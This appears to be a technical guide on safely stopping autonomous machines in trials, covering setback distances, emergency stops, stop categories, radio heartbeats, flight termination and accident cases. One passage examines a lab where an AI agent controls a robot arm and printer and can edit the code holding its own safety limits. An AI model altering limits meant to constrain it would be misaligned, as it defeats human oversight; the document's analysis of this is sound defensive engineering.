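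Risk estimates for rocket launches are also uncertain, and the Range Commanders Council acknowledges that their 90 per cent confidence bounds can span several orders of magnitude. Even so, a range can skip the uncertainty analysis if the estimate is below a third of the group limit, or about 33 casualties per million missions for the public. That threefold margin seems small when the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, though it helps that the usual methods deliberately overstate the risk. The council also recommends keeping people out of the area, or fitting a flight safety system, even when the calculated risk is low.

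### How far inside the boundary must a stop begin?

Containment avoids most of these probabilities, but it fails if the stop comes too late. The machine keeps moving while people and equipment react, and it usually travels further after the stop has acted. The setback distance, the gap between the line at which someone or something must trigger the stop and the boundary that the machine must not cross, has to cover both:

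$$d = v\,t + s$$

In this formula, d is the setback distance, v is the speed, t is the total delay and s is the distance covered after the stop acts. The total delay includes the age of the last position reading and the time it takes to notice and decide, for the signal to arrive and for the equipment to work. A person in the loop may account for most of the delay. It could be much longer if the instruction has to pass through air traffic control. The 2001 supplement mentions up to 30 seconds for control actions between controllers and ordinary crewed aircraft. An aircraft flying at 50 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time.

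As an illustration, take an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second, 300 metres above the ground, with a total delay of five seconds. It covers 250 metres before any stop acts. If the stop cuts the engine and the aircraft glides ten metres forward for every metre it descends, it travels another 3,000 metres:

$$d = 50 \times 5 + 300 \times 10 = 3{,}250\ \text{m}$$

If the stop opens a parachute instead, and the aircraft comes down at six metres a second, the descent takes 50 seconds. A wind of ten metres a second carries it 500 metres in that time:

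$$d = 50 \times 5 + \frac{300}{6} \times 10 = 750\ \text{m}$$

The comparison slightly understates how far the aircraft travels after an engine cut because it leaves out the wind. If the aircraft glides at 50 metres a second, it takes a minute to come down, and a tailwind of the same speed as the wind in the parachute case would add 600 metres. The parachute figure is also optimistic because it assumes that the parachute opens at once.

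On a square range ten kilometres across, a setback of 3,250 metres on every side leaves only about 12 per cent of the area for flying, while a setback of 750 metres leaves 72 per cent. The choice of stop could therefore decide whether a small range can host the trial. Cutting the engine does not stop an aeroplane immediately, because it can still glide.

A failed aircraft may also come down in an unplanned way. The Range Commanders Council's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishap Taxonomy for Range Safety Reviews* (2016) distinguishes, among other conditions, a directed glide, an undirected glide, a break-up in the air, a parachute descent away from the recovery area and a "flyaway", in which the aircraft keeps flying with nobody directing it. The aircraft travels a different distance in each case, so a team should calculate the setback for every outcome it can't rule out and use the longest. No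 setback is long enough for a flyaway with full tanks, so the team must make sure the stop would end that flight too.

For a ground vehicle, the distance after the stop acts is the braking distance, which is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. A vehicle moving at ten metres a second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds and brakes that slow it by four metres a second every second, needs:

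$$d = 10 \times 1.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 15 + 12.5 = 27.5\ \text{m}$$

This example is also only an illustration. On loose gravel that halves the deceleration, the distance grows to 40 metres. At twice the speed on the original surface, it grows to 80 metres, because the braking distance quadruples. A speed limit is therefore one of the easiest ways to fit a trial into a small area.

### Turning the figures into rules

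Every assumption in the calculation has to become a limit on the trial, or the result no longer holds. The parachute example assumed a speed of 50 metres a second, a height of 300 metres and a wind of ten metres a second, so the crew must not fly faster, higher or in stronger winds than that. Somebody also has to measure the wind at the aircraft's height, since it may be much weaker at the control room. Under 323-18, the range must be able to monitor the weather and detect radio interference well enough to support decisions that affect safety.

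The team then draws the lines on the map. Suppose it adds 250 metres to the setback for position errors and gusts, which puts the stop line 1,000 metres inside the outer boundary. The written rule might be, "The test conductor shall open the parachute as soon as the aircraft crosses the stop line." A warning line 500 metres further in gives the crew ten seconds at full speed to turn the aircraft round normally. If the wind rises to 15 metres a second, the drift grows to 750 metres and uses up the 250-metre allowance, so the wind limit should stay at ten metres a second.

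The cleared area has to extend to the outer boundary, because the aircraft may come down anywhere inside it. Anyone who must stay there, such as a camera operator, counts towards the risk to range staff and should be under cover if possible. The Range Commanders Council also wants routes to avoid fuel depots, power plants, ammunition stores and other places where a crash could set off a worse accident.

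A stop line works only while somebody knows where the aircraft is. The Range Commanders Council's 2001 supplement suggests conditions for ending a flight, including the loss of all tracking data and an aircraft's failure to head for its return point after losing its radio link. The crew can calculate how long to wait from the aircraft's speed and the distance between the warning line and the stop line. An aircraft last seen at the warning line could reach the stop line in ten seconds, so the conductor can wait at most ten seconds for the signal to return. The wait must be shorter if the last reading put the aircraft closer to the stop line.

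The supplement also covers the risk that the rules might lead someone to destroy a healthy aircraft. This could happen if the warning line is so close to the stop line that the crew has no time to turn. Moving the warning line inwards leaves somewhat less usable airspace, but losing aircraft to late turns is much worse.

### Widening the limits

Early limits are deliberately tight. The Range Commanders Council's *User Guide for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations on the National Ranges* (2019) describes a test aircraft that starts above a minimum threshold of safety, with range controls that "presumably" lessen as the programme makes the system safer. The guide gives no scale for how far controls can be relaxed on a given amount of evidence, so the working group has to propose one.

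It helps to match each limit to its evidence, using hours without a failure to judge how many people can live under the route and timed practice stops to judge the setback. If the aircraft responds within three seconds in each of 20 practice stops, the team could argue for reducing the distance allowed for the response delay from 250 metres to 150. The team should use the slowest response, not the average, and still keep a margin, because the next stop has about a one in twenty chance of being slower than all 20.

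The test conditions also have to match those the new limits would allow. A hundred hours without incident at 30 metres a second in calm air are weak evidence that flying at 50 metres a second in a crosswind is safe. A team that raises the speed, height and wind limits together will struggle to explain any problem that follows, so there is good reason to change one at a time.

Loosening one limit may mean tightening another. If the team in the parachute example raises the ceiling from 300 to 600 metres, the drift doubles and the setback grows from 750 to 1,250 metres, which leaves the aircraft less ground to fly over.

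A written safety argument can also support a wider limit. NASA's *Certificate of Authorization (COA) Safety Case for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (sUAS)* (2022) makes such an argument for a plan to expand small drone flights beyond the operator's sight at the Langley Research Center in Virginia.

New evidence can also move a limit inwards. If a practice stop takes seven seconds when the calculation allowed five, the setback in the aircraft example grows by 100 metres, and the team should move the stop line before the next flight.

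## How do hard stops, emergency stops and power cut-offs work?

A stop line protects people only if something reliably stops the machine there. A steel block can stop a robot arm without a signal or a decision. A drone's parachute may need a person, a transmitter, a receiver and a charged battery, any of which can fail.

### Restraints that need no signal

Some basic industrial robots depend on hard stops, such as steel blocks, for everyday work. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes robots that have no position sensors and instead use mechanical stops and limit switches to control their joints. A limit switch is an electrical switch that the joint presses when it reaches a set position, so it needs a working circuit, while a mechanical stop only has to be strong enough to halt the joint.

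A test team can add blocks to a robot arm to keep it away from the people beside it. Blocks on a remotely operated gun mount could keep the barrel from swinging towards the control room, even if the aiming software commands it. However, the blocks limit the barrel's direction only relative to the mount. If the mount is on a driverless vehicle, the vehicle could still turn and point the barrel at the control room, so the team would also have to anchor the vehicle or cut the power to the trigger.

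The block has to absorb the energy of whatever hits it. The average force is:

$$F = \frac{m v^2}{2x}$$

Here m is the moving mass, v is its speed and x is the distance the block or its rubber pad compresses. A ten-kilogram mass that hits a pad at two metres a second and compresses it by ten millimetres produces a force of 2,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 kilograms. At four metres a second the force is 8,000 newtons, and a motor that is still pushing adds to it. A block that held in one trial may therefore break in the next if the team doubles the arm's speed.

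A tether can restrain a drone. A five-kilogram drone circling at 15 metres a second on a 20-metre line pulls with about 56 newtons. If it flies straight outwards at that speed and the line stretches by a metre as it stops the drone, the average pull is about 560 newtons. The team should choose a line that can take this sudden pull, and keep people back by more than the line's length to allow for the stretch and the size of the drone.

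A tether can also make a test more useful. Healy, Pontillo and colleagues, from the University of Bristol and Airbus, propose testing shape-changing wings on an uncrewed aircraft held on a steady elliptical path by a tether. In free flight, results are harder to repeat, and the fear of losing the aircraft limits what teams will try. The researchers explored the benefits numerically. Their work supports tethering as a way of collecting data, but it is weaker evidence that a tether would hold a runaway aircraft.

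Flying indoors puts walls or a net around the trial, and these work without a signal. It suits small drones and removes the wind, but satellite navigation works poorly inside most buildings, so the software may have to use different position sensors from those it will use outdoors. Limiting the fuel load also works without a signal, as long as the test range is big enough to contain the distance the aircraft can fly on that fuel.

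### Caps on speed and force

Where a team can't block a machine's path, it can make the machine too slow or too weak to do much harm. The torque of an electric motor, its turning force, is roughly proportional to the current:

$$\tau = k I$$

A motor's torque τ equals the current I multiplied by k, a constant for the motor. A motor with a constant of 0.1 newton-metres per ampere and a limit of 20 amperes can produce two newton-metres. Ignoring friction, a 50-to-1 gearbox raises that to 100 newton-metres, enough for a one-metre arm to push with 100 newtons. Halving the current limit halves that force. Supply voltage limits speed in much the same way, so a team could run the first trials on a lower-voltage battery.

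A heavy arm that is already moving fast will hit hard even with a current limit, and if it brakes with its motor, a lower limit also weakens the braking. It therefore makes sense to cap both speed and current.

A cap protects people from the software being tested only if that software can't change it. Engineers may store a current limit in the motor drive, the unit that feeds power to the motor, but that limit doesn't protect people from the software if the autonomy computer can send the drive a new value over the cable that carries its ordinary commands. Commands can't change a fuse's rating, although a fuse may take several seconds to blow at a modest overload.

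Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, propose safety circuits close to the actuators (the motors and other parts that move a machine). These circuits would clamp the actuators or limit thrust whatever the higher-level software commands. The proposal is a concept, with no complete prototype or performance measurements. Still, putting the limit next to the motor makes sense because it leaves fewer places where a faulty command could bypass it.

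### From the button to the brake

An emergency stop needs a person or a lost signal to trigger it, but a good one doesn't need the machine's software. On a robot with a red button wired to its power supply, a small current flows through the button to a safety relay while the robot runs. The relay is a switching unit built for this job. It keeps a contactor closed, and the contactor, a heavy-duty switch, carries the current for the motors. Electricity also holds the brakes off against a spring. Pressing the button starts the following sequence:

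1. The button's contacts open and latch, which interrupts the small current.
2. The safety relay loses its input and cuts the supply to the contactor's coil.
3. A spring opens the contactor, and the motors lose power.
4. The brakes lose power too, and their springs clamp them on.

A loss of current triggers every step, so a cut wire or a loose plug has the same effect as pressing the button. Engineers often run two separate circuits through the button, and the safety relay stops the machine if either one opens. The autonomy software isn't part of the sequence, so it can't prevent the stop even if it crashes or commands full speed.

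*Emergency stop system* (Nagle, 2003) describes how a stop worked in a vehicle that a Californian team was preparing for the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The computer could drive only while three red buttons, a radio receiver and an output from the computer itself all kept a circuit closed. If any of them opened it, a relay switched off the ignition and connected the battery directly to the brake actuator, which pressed the brake until a pressure switch detected enough force. An electromagnet on the throttle also lost power, so the throttle dropped to idle.

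This design was only partly fail-safe. The engine stopped if electrical power failed, but the brakes needed power to engage, so a dead battery could have left the vehicle rolling. Nagle noted that the brake actuator, the relay, the pressure switch and a circuit breaker had no backup, and left open whether that was good enough.

A rival team planned to address the same weakness with an extra brake cylinder. Murray, Burdick and colleagues (2005), in *DARPA Technical Paper*, describe Alice, a converted van from the California Institute of Technology with four air-driven pistons for ordinary braking. A fifth cylinder would fire if the van lost power. This is a better arrangement as long as that cylinder has its own stored pressure, because the power failure that disables the ordinary brakes would also apply the spare one.

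### What the machinery standards require

The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the principles for emergency stops on most machines. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, without interfering with protective ones such as releasing a trapped person. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset itself must not restart it. The 2015 edition is still in force, and ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

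ISO also wants people to be able to press the button without first thinking about the consequences. But a hovering drone will fall if the button cuts its power, so the test team has to think about the consequences in advance and clear the ground below. The standard excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, which may well include an aeroplane in flight.

Cutting all the power can be dangerous on the ground too. If an arm is holding a steel plate with an electromagnet, the plate will fall. ISO notes that some equipment, including magnetic chucks and brakes, may have to keep running. It also treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

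A sensor can trigger a protective stop before anyone notices the danger. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Microsoft also requires safety mats, which detect a person's weight, to respond to 30 kilograms on a disc 80 millimetres across, placed anywhere on the mat.

### Three ways to stop a motor

ISO 13850 leaves the electrical details to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), usually called IEC 60204-1. The current edition is the sixth, from 2016, as amended by IEC's *Amendment 1* (2021), and a seventh is in development. IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* also describes in NFPA 79, an American standard for industrial machinery.

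| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards | Suitable as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once, then coasts or brakes mechanically | Off | Yes |
| 1 | Slows under control, then loses power | Off | Yes |
| 2 | Slows under control and holds its position | On | No |

According to JVL, a motor manufacturer, the choice between a category 0 and a category 1 emergency stop depends on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 0 has fewer parts that can fail, but the machine may keep moving for some time. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people not to enter the machine's working area while it coasts. Category 1 usually stops a fast or heavy machine sooner because the motor helps slow it.

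*Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for the IRC5 robot-arm controller, describes typical category 0 and category 1 stops. In a category 0 stop, the controller immediately cuts power to the drive units. In a category 1 stop, it uses the motors to slow the arm and cuts the power after about one second.

Schneider Electric does not count the controlled slowing in a category 1 stop as safety-relevant, so a cautious team shouldn't rely on it. An arm that slows steadily from one metre a second to a halt in one second moves half a metre. If the slowing fails, the arm covers a full metre in that second before the power goes off, then travels further while its mechanical brakes stop it. The team should keep people outside this longer distance.

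Many modern motor drives have these functions built in. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches category 0 to safe torque off (STO) and category 1 to a timed version of safe stop 1 (SS1-t). STO keeps the drive from producing torque, and no contactor is needed to disconnect it. However, the motor can still turn if an outside force such as gravity moves it, so a raised arm also needs a brake.

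In a category 2 stop, as Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains, the motor keeps its power and all its control functions while the drive monitors its position. A team might use this to hold a robot arm still between test runs. A category 2 stop is unsuitable as an emergency stop because the motor still has the power to move the arm.

### Stopping by radio

A driverless vehicle may be too far away, or moving too fast, for anyone to reach a stop button on its side. Someone can carry a wireless stop button instead, but if the receiver gets no stop command, the vehicle may be driving safely or the radio may have failed.

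Wireless emergency stops usually rely on a heartbeat, a message meaning "all is well" that the transmitter repeats several times a second. The receiver keeps the vehicle's power circuit closed only while the messages arrive. The vehicle stops when someone presses the stop button, which ends the messages, and also when the transmitter's battery runs out or a hill blocks the signal.

Radio links lose occasional messages even when nothing is wrong, so the receiver has to tolerate a few missed messages. Suppose the transmitter sends ten messages a second and one in ten goes missing at random. The team can then calculate how much tolerating each extra missed message delays a stop and reduces false stops.

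| Missed messages in a row before stopping | Delay | Distance covered at 10 metres a second | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 3 m | About 32 an hour |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 5 m | About one every three hours |
| 8 | 0.8 s | 8 m | About one every 3,000 hours |

Waiting for eight missed messages instead of three adds only five metres to the distance the vehicle travels before it stops. But real radio losses come in bursts, so a vehicle passing behind a building will probably stop even with the higher limit. Moving the transmitter or adding another one is a better fix. If the team instead keeps raising the limit until the false stops end, it also lengthens the delay in a real emergency.

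### Pause and disable

For the Grand Challenge final on 8 October 2005, DARPA gave every team the same government-owned wireless stop to fit to its vehicle. Staff tested the stops before they evaluated how well the vehicles drove. According to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006), 23 vehicles then started a 132-mile desert route, usually at least five minutes apart. Each was followed by a control vehicle whose crew could stop the vehicle ahead. The command centre, which tracked every vehicle through radio towers on four hilltops, could also stop them.

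The system had separate modes for running a vehicle, pausing it so that it could continue later, and disabling it, which shut it down. Being able to pause makes people more willing to stop a vehicle early, because a mistaken pause loses only a few minutes. With only a disable button, a crew might wait too long for fear of ending a team's race.

TerraMax, a large truck, showed how useful a resumable stop could be. DARPA halted it at sunset, about 80 miles into the route, to protect the crew of its control vehicle. The truck spent the night in the desert in autonomous mode with its engine running to power its computers, then continued at sunrise and finished the course. A vehicle in that state could move if the stop failed, so a team should disable it before sending anyone to work on it.

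Alice's own software could also pause the van, and Murray and colleagues used this feature extensively while testing the route-planning programs. A software pause is convenient when a program detects a problem, but it gives no protection if the program that should trigger it has failed. The van therefore also had a hardware trigger for the stop.

For a later contest in which robots explored underground courses, DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) sets out three levels of stop: a wireless stop built by each team, a receiver supplied by DARPA and a button on the robot. The receiver weighed nine grams, and every mobile robot over half a kilogram had to carry one. The robot had to halt within 30 seconds of the receiver getting a stop command.

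This receiver's output stayed low during normal operation and went high only when a stop command arrived, so a robot that lost its radio signal kept running. That suited the contest, because a stop triggered by the loss of a heartbeat could have halted a robot every time it went round a bend and lost its signal. DARPA mainly needed the receiver to halt robots after a run so that staff could go in and collect them.

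With this design, a broken wire or a dead receiver looks the same as normal operation, so staff would need other evidence that a robot had stopped before they approached it. The high output also held only until someone reset the receiver or the receiver restarted, so a brief loss of power could have put a stopped robot back into running mode. ISO's rule on deliberate resets is meant to prevent this. At walking pace, a robot could also cover about 40 metres in the permitted 30 seconds.

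A robot's own software could read the DARPA receiver and carry out the stop. The 2020 rules of IGVC, a contest for student-built ground vehicles, were stricter and required both the button on the vehicle and the wireless stop to work through hardware, with no software in control. The wireless stop had to work from at least 100 feet (30 metres) away, and the judges held it during the main driving events. IGVC's approach is the better model for a vehicle above ground near people.

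### Ending a flight

Removing power halts most ground vehicles, but an aircraft still has to come down somewhere. A flight termination system brings it down while the range can still choose roughly where. The equipment is separate from the aircraft's ordinary controls because those may have failed already. On command, it typically works as follows:

1. A safety officer sees the aircraft cross the stop line, or loses track of it, and sends a coded command from a transmitter that the range controls.
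2. A dedicated receiver on the aircraft picks up the signal and checks the code, so that stray radio signals don't end the flight. Some systems need one command to arm and another to terminate.
3. The receiver connects a separate battery to the termination device.
4. The device shuts off the engine, opens a parachute, forces the aircraft into a dive or fires an explosive charge.

A small drone may need only a parachute. Explosives suit rockets and missiles because their engines may be impossible to switch off and could push them a long way in the wrong direction. A charge can break open the motor and end the thrust, but it also scatters debris over a wider area. Cutting an aeroplane's engine is simpler and leaves the aircraft in one piece, but the aircraft can then glide a long way.

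The command also has to reach the aircraft. The Earth's curve limits how far radio signals can travel near the ground, and engineers estimate the distance like this:

$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

Here d is the distance in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a ten-metre mast on flat land, a signal can reach an aircraft 50 kilometres away only while the aircraft is more than about 80 metres up. If the aircraft is descending out of control at ten metres a second from 300 metres, the officer has about 22 seconds before the link is lost. Hills shorten this time, and a taller mast or a second transmitter lengthens it.

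Automatic termination works without the radio link. A separate unit on board compares the vehicle's position with limits the range has loaded in advance, and ends the flight if the vehicle crosses one. NASA flew an early test unit on a sounding rocket from White Sands, New Mexico, on 5 April 2006. The unit had two processors in one case and got the rocket's position from two satellite-navigation receivers.

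An automatic unit works beyond radio range and responds faster than a person, but it can destroy a healthy aircraft if its position reading is wrong. A second receiver helps if one breaks, but not if jamming affects both. The team has to state every rule precisely before take-off, because the unit can't identify harmless exceptions that a safety officer would recognise at once.

A European project, SAFETERM, tried to choose a better place for the aircraft to come down. The companies GMV and AERTEC developed it with sponsorship from the European Defence Agency. ASDNews' *AERTEC Completes UAS Tarsis Test Campaign* (2022) reports the final flight tests, in which an uncrewed aircraft, the TARSIS 75, carried the prototype at a test centre in Jaén, Spain.

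SAFETERM is for an aircraft that has lost its radio link and then has an emergency that puts its planned termination areas out of reach. The system uses machine learning to find another landing area away from buildings, roads and inhabited places, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *AERTEC Completes Testing of AI/ML Technologies for UAS Emergency Landings* (2022). This could be useful on a long flight over mixed terrain, where nobody can choose a safe spot in advance for every possible failure.

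But the aircraft must still be able to fly to the spot SAFETERM chooses. SAFETERM can also choose badly, so it would need testing as a learning-enabled system. A range would be wise to have a simple engine cut or parachute as a backup, and to test SAFETERM first over land where any spot it chose would be safe.

### When the radio link is lost

An aircraft that loses its ordinary control link does not usually have to end its flight immediately. Instead, it follows a lost-link plan that the team loaded before take-off. For example, it might fly straight for five seconds in case the signal returns, climb to improve reception and then follow a set route to an empty area. If the link were still down, it would circle there and land before running out of fuel.

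Each stage uses time and space. The team has to include the five seconds of waiting in its setback distance. The climb needs clear airspace above, and the operators of other aircraft on the range need to know the plan so they can avoid that airspace.

A lost-link plan is a sensible first response, but the aircraft's own software normally flies the route, so a failure like the Fire Scout's can stop the plan from working. The plan therefore needs a separate termination system as a backup.

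An aircraft with a termination receiver has a control link and a termination link, and the right response depends on which one fails. If the control link fails while the termination link works, the range can let the aircraft follow its plan, because a safety officer can still end the flight. If the termination link fails, the pilot should bring the aircraft back at once, even if it's flying perfectly, because the last safeguard is gone. If both fail, an automatic unit could wait briefly for either to return and then end the flight.

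As with lost tracking data, the time allowed should shrink as the aircraft nears the boundary. A fixed countdown would be too long near the boundary or needlessly short far from it.

### A robot that builds circuit boards

Small laboratories combine several of these measures too. *JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a bench at the University of Georgia where an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks) designs, builds and tests circuit boards. The agent uses Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, to control a robot arm, a circuit printer and other machines. In its first complete run, it built and tested an electronic filter in 2 hours and 39 minutes without human help.

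Code limits how fast the arm can move, how hot the printer's bed can get and how long it can stay hot. The arm must also keep out of a box-shaped zone around each machine. The zones change with each machine's state, so the arm may enter one part of the printer only when the printer reports that its moving carriage is out of the way. The heating program switches the heater off if the bed gets too hot or takes too long to warm up. It also does so if it no longer receives temperature readings, just as a lost heartbeat triggers a stop.

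The agent first rehearses each experiment in a simulation of the bench. Rehearsals found five defects before the agent used any material. Each new motion then runs on the real bench at reduced speed, with a person at the emergency stop. When a new machine arrives, the agent may only read from it until the records contain its limits, its emergency stop and a safe position, none of which may be assumed.

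These are good rules, but the limits in code may not be fully independent of the agent. The agent wrote the device drivers and the programs that operate each machine, and it can write files in the repository that holds the bench's control code and settings. It also adjusts the printer's limit on how uneven a board may be, without a person setting the values. That is reasonable because this limit protects the board, but for limits that protect people, a laboratory should use settings that the agent has no permission to change.

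The laboratory's safety rules require someone to stand by the arm's emergency stop throughout every run. This person, who watches without touching the bench, is the laboratory's most independent safeguard. A laboratory that copies the arrangement should check which machines the button stops. A button that stops only the arm would leave the printer's heater on, and the simulation covers temperatures of up to 240°C.

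### Comparing the devices

The last column below matters most when the software is new.

| Device | Trigger | Resulting state | Dependence on the tested software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop or tether | Contact, or a tight line | Confined, but possibly still under power | None |
| Limited fuel | Empty tank | Engine off; coasting or gliding | None |
| Cap on current or voltage | Always active | Moving with less force or speed | None, if the software can't change the cap |
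| Wired emergency stop | Pressed button or broken circuit | Halted, with motor power off | None, if the circuit bypasses the software |
| Wireless stop with a heartbeat | Pressed button or lost signal | Halted | None, if the receiver cuts the power directly |
| DARPA's underground receiver | Stop command only | Halted within 30 seconds | High, if the robot's software reads the receiver |
| Pause command | Radio command or software | Halted, with the engine running | Often high |
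| Flight termination on command | Coded radio command | Engine off, parachute open or vehicle destroyed | None, if all the equipment is separate |
| Automatic flight termination | Broken limit or, in some systems, lost links | Engine off, parachute open or vehicle destroyed | None, if the unit has its own position source |
| Lost-link plan | Loss of the control link | Circling, returning or landing | High, if the autopilot is under test |
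| Limits in the laboratory robot's code | Value outside its limit | Motion blocked or heater off | Potentially high, since the agent wrote much of the bench's code |

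## How can a stop fail or cause harm, and how is its reliability shown?

The equipment that ends a trial can wreck a machine or hurt someone. It may fail to act when the crew needs it, or trigger when nobody wants it to. It may work as designed but leave the machine somewhere dangerous, such as adrift in front of another boat. Or it may halt the machine but leave the power on, so that the machine can start again once people have walked up to it. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse, so a working group should consider all four before settling on a design.

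### When the stop does nothing

A broken stop is hard to notice. Like the receiver in DARPA's underground contest, a termination receiver with a dead battery may seem to be working until somebody sends the command. Clear public cases from trials are scarce, presumably because few trials need their last safeguard. The closest is the 2010 Fire Scout incident, in which the aircraft lost its radio link and did not begin its programmed return to base.

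Even a stop that triggers on a lost signal can fail this way. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (Standard 319, 2025) warns designers about faults that prevent a vehicle from detecting that it has lost its control signal. For example, a radio might keep passing the last good message to the vehicle's computer, which would accept each repeat as a new heartbeat and let the vehicle keep going. Numbering the messages solves this particular problem, because the computer can then reject repeats.

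The standard also allows a fail-safe that acts only when both the control link and the termination link are lost. This saves aircraft, since a dropout on one radio can't end the flight. But a fault that hides the loss of either link will block the fail-safe.

### When it acts without cause

On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed US reconnaissance aircraft, was flying at 41,000 feet over China Lake in California when it rolled over and dived into the desert. It had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*.

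Staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada had been testing the termination command while preparing for the aircraft's first planned exercise. They didn't know that one of the aircraft was already flying, according to *Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the programme. That aircraft "responded exactly as designed". There was nobody on board or on the ground to disregard the command, as a pilot might have done.

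Norris, an aviation reporter, put the distance to the transmitter at more than 250 kilometres. FlightGlobal reported that the rules required ranges to coordinate frequencies only within a single training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different ones. The rule is reasonable for low aircraft because, by the usual formula for radio range, a drone at 300 metres can't receive a signal from a ten-metre mast more than about 85 kilometres away. At 41,000 feet (about 12,500 metres), the limit is about 470 kilometres.

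AP (1999) reported that the aircraft had flown so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest. If so, its own range might have been unable to end the flight at the moment another range ended it by accident.

The crash, caused by the aircraft's last safeguard, cost about $45 million and destroyed the programme's only integrated set of sensors. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999) records that nobody was hurt because the aircraft came down on empty ground inside a restricted area.

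A similar loss followed in November 2001, when a US Army missile launched from Kodiak, Alaska, blew up while flying normally within its limits. According to NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001), this happened as control of the missile's termination receiver passed from a ground transmitter to one aboard an aircraft. The two losses prompted work on a termination system with encrypted commands, which *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* describes.

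Encryption lets a receiver ignore commands that don't carry the right key. It might not have saved the Global Hawk, though, if Nellis had already loaded that aircraft's key for the coming exercise. Encryption can also make a stop fail, because a receiver with the wrong key will reject a genuine command. Somebody therefore has to check the keys before each flight, and ranges still have to tell each other when they plan to transmit.

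A false trip can also start inside the machine. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. One cut power to its six propellers 217 feet above the ground, and the other did the same at 183 feet four minutes later, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report. Faulty height readings had caused the software to register a landing. Cutting power after an actual landing is a sensible precaution because it protects anyone who walks up to the drone.

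Bloomberg and the official record both attribute the wrong readings to a software update, but it is unclear whether rain contributed. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar, a sensor that measures height with laser pulses, more prone to error in rain. The official accident report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the official record, which gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

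### When stopping is the danger

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix its software, another drone boat hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). A working emergency stop would have left the first boat just as exposed as this unplanned stall did. In a trial with several vehicles, stopping one should therefore pause the others, or at least send them a warning.

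A robot that balances on two legs needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall. If the robot weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a ten-kilogram weight dropped from nearly five metres. Pressing the stop button without thinking, which is the usual advice, is then risky for anyone standing closer to the robot than its height. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay stable.

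A test team could have the robot crouch before it loses power, which is a category 1 stop. But the crouch depends on the balancing software, which may be what has failed. For early trials, a better safeguard would be an overhead line that catches the robot, with a clear floor in case the line breaks.

An aircraft may have no harmless way to stop. Standard 319 requires a drone whose flight has been terminated to be unstable and unable to glide, so that it falls within an area the range has already cleared. This is why the Global Hawk set its flaps for a spiral instead of gliding with its engine off. The standard lets the aircraft's owner decide whether to use a parachute.

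A machine that chooses its own landing place may have none available. On 21 February 2025, Amazon tested this at Pendleton by putting a cart in an MK30's delivery area and flying another drone above it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, says in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) that the flight ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30. The team had deliberately made the test difficult, which is a good reason to run it on a closed range. A planner should still ask what the machine will do if every landing place is blocked.

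### Stopped but still live

In December 1999, another Global Hawk landed at Edwards and came to a complete stop on the runway, then suddenly accelerated, left the runway and collapsed its nose gear. Liang (2000) reported in *Air Force* that an Air Force investigation blamed a software fault. The accident could have been much worse if a ground crew had walked out to meet the aircraft when it stopped.

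On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a California harbour when the drone boat received what a Navy spokesperson called "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The drone boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction, but the Navy did not answer (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

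If somebody had disconnected the engine's power or fuel before attaching the towline, no command from any source could have started it and endangered the support boat's crew. Engineers call this isolation, and it requires more than pressing a stop button. Someone has to remove the energy, make sure nobody else can restore it, and then try to start the machine to check. On a small drone, this can be as simple as unplugging the battery and keeping the plug in a pocket. Isolation also has to deal with energy stored in the machine, such as in a raised arm or in compressed air in a brake cylinder.

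Some tests need the power on. On 7 September 2023, a test engineer at Gray Butte Airfield in California died after walking into the propeller of an MQ-9A, a large remotely piloted aircraft, during a ground test. According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2024), the team had the engine running while it checked new software for electromagnetic interference. The MQ-9A's propeller is at the back, and the engineer was walking behind the wing to take readings from the weapons.

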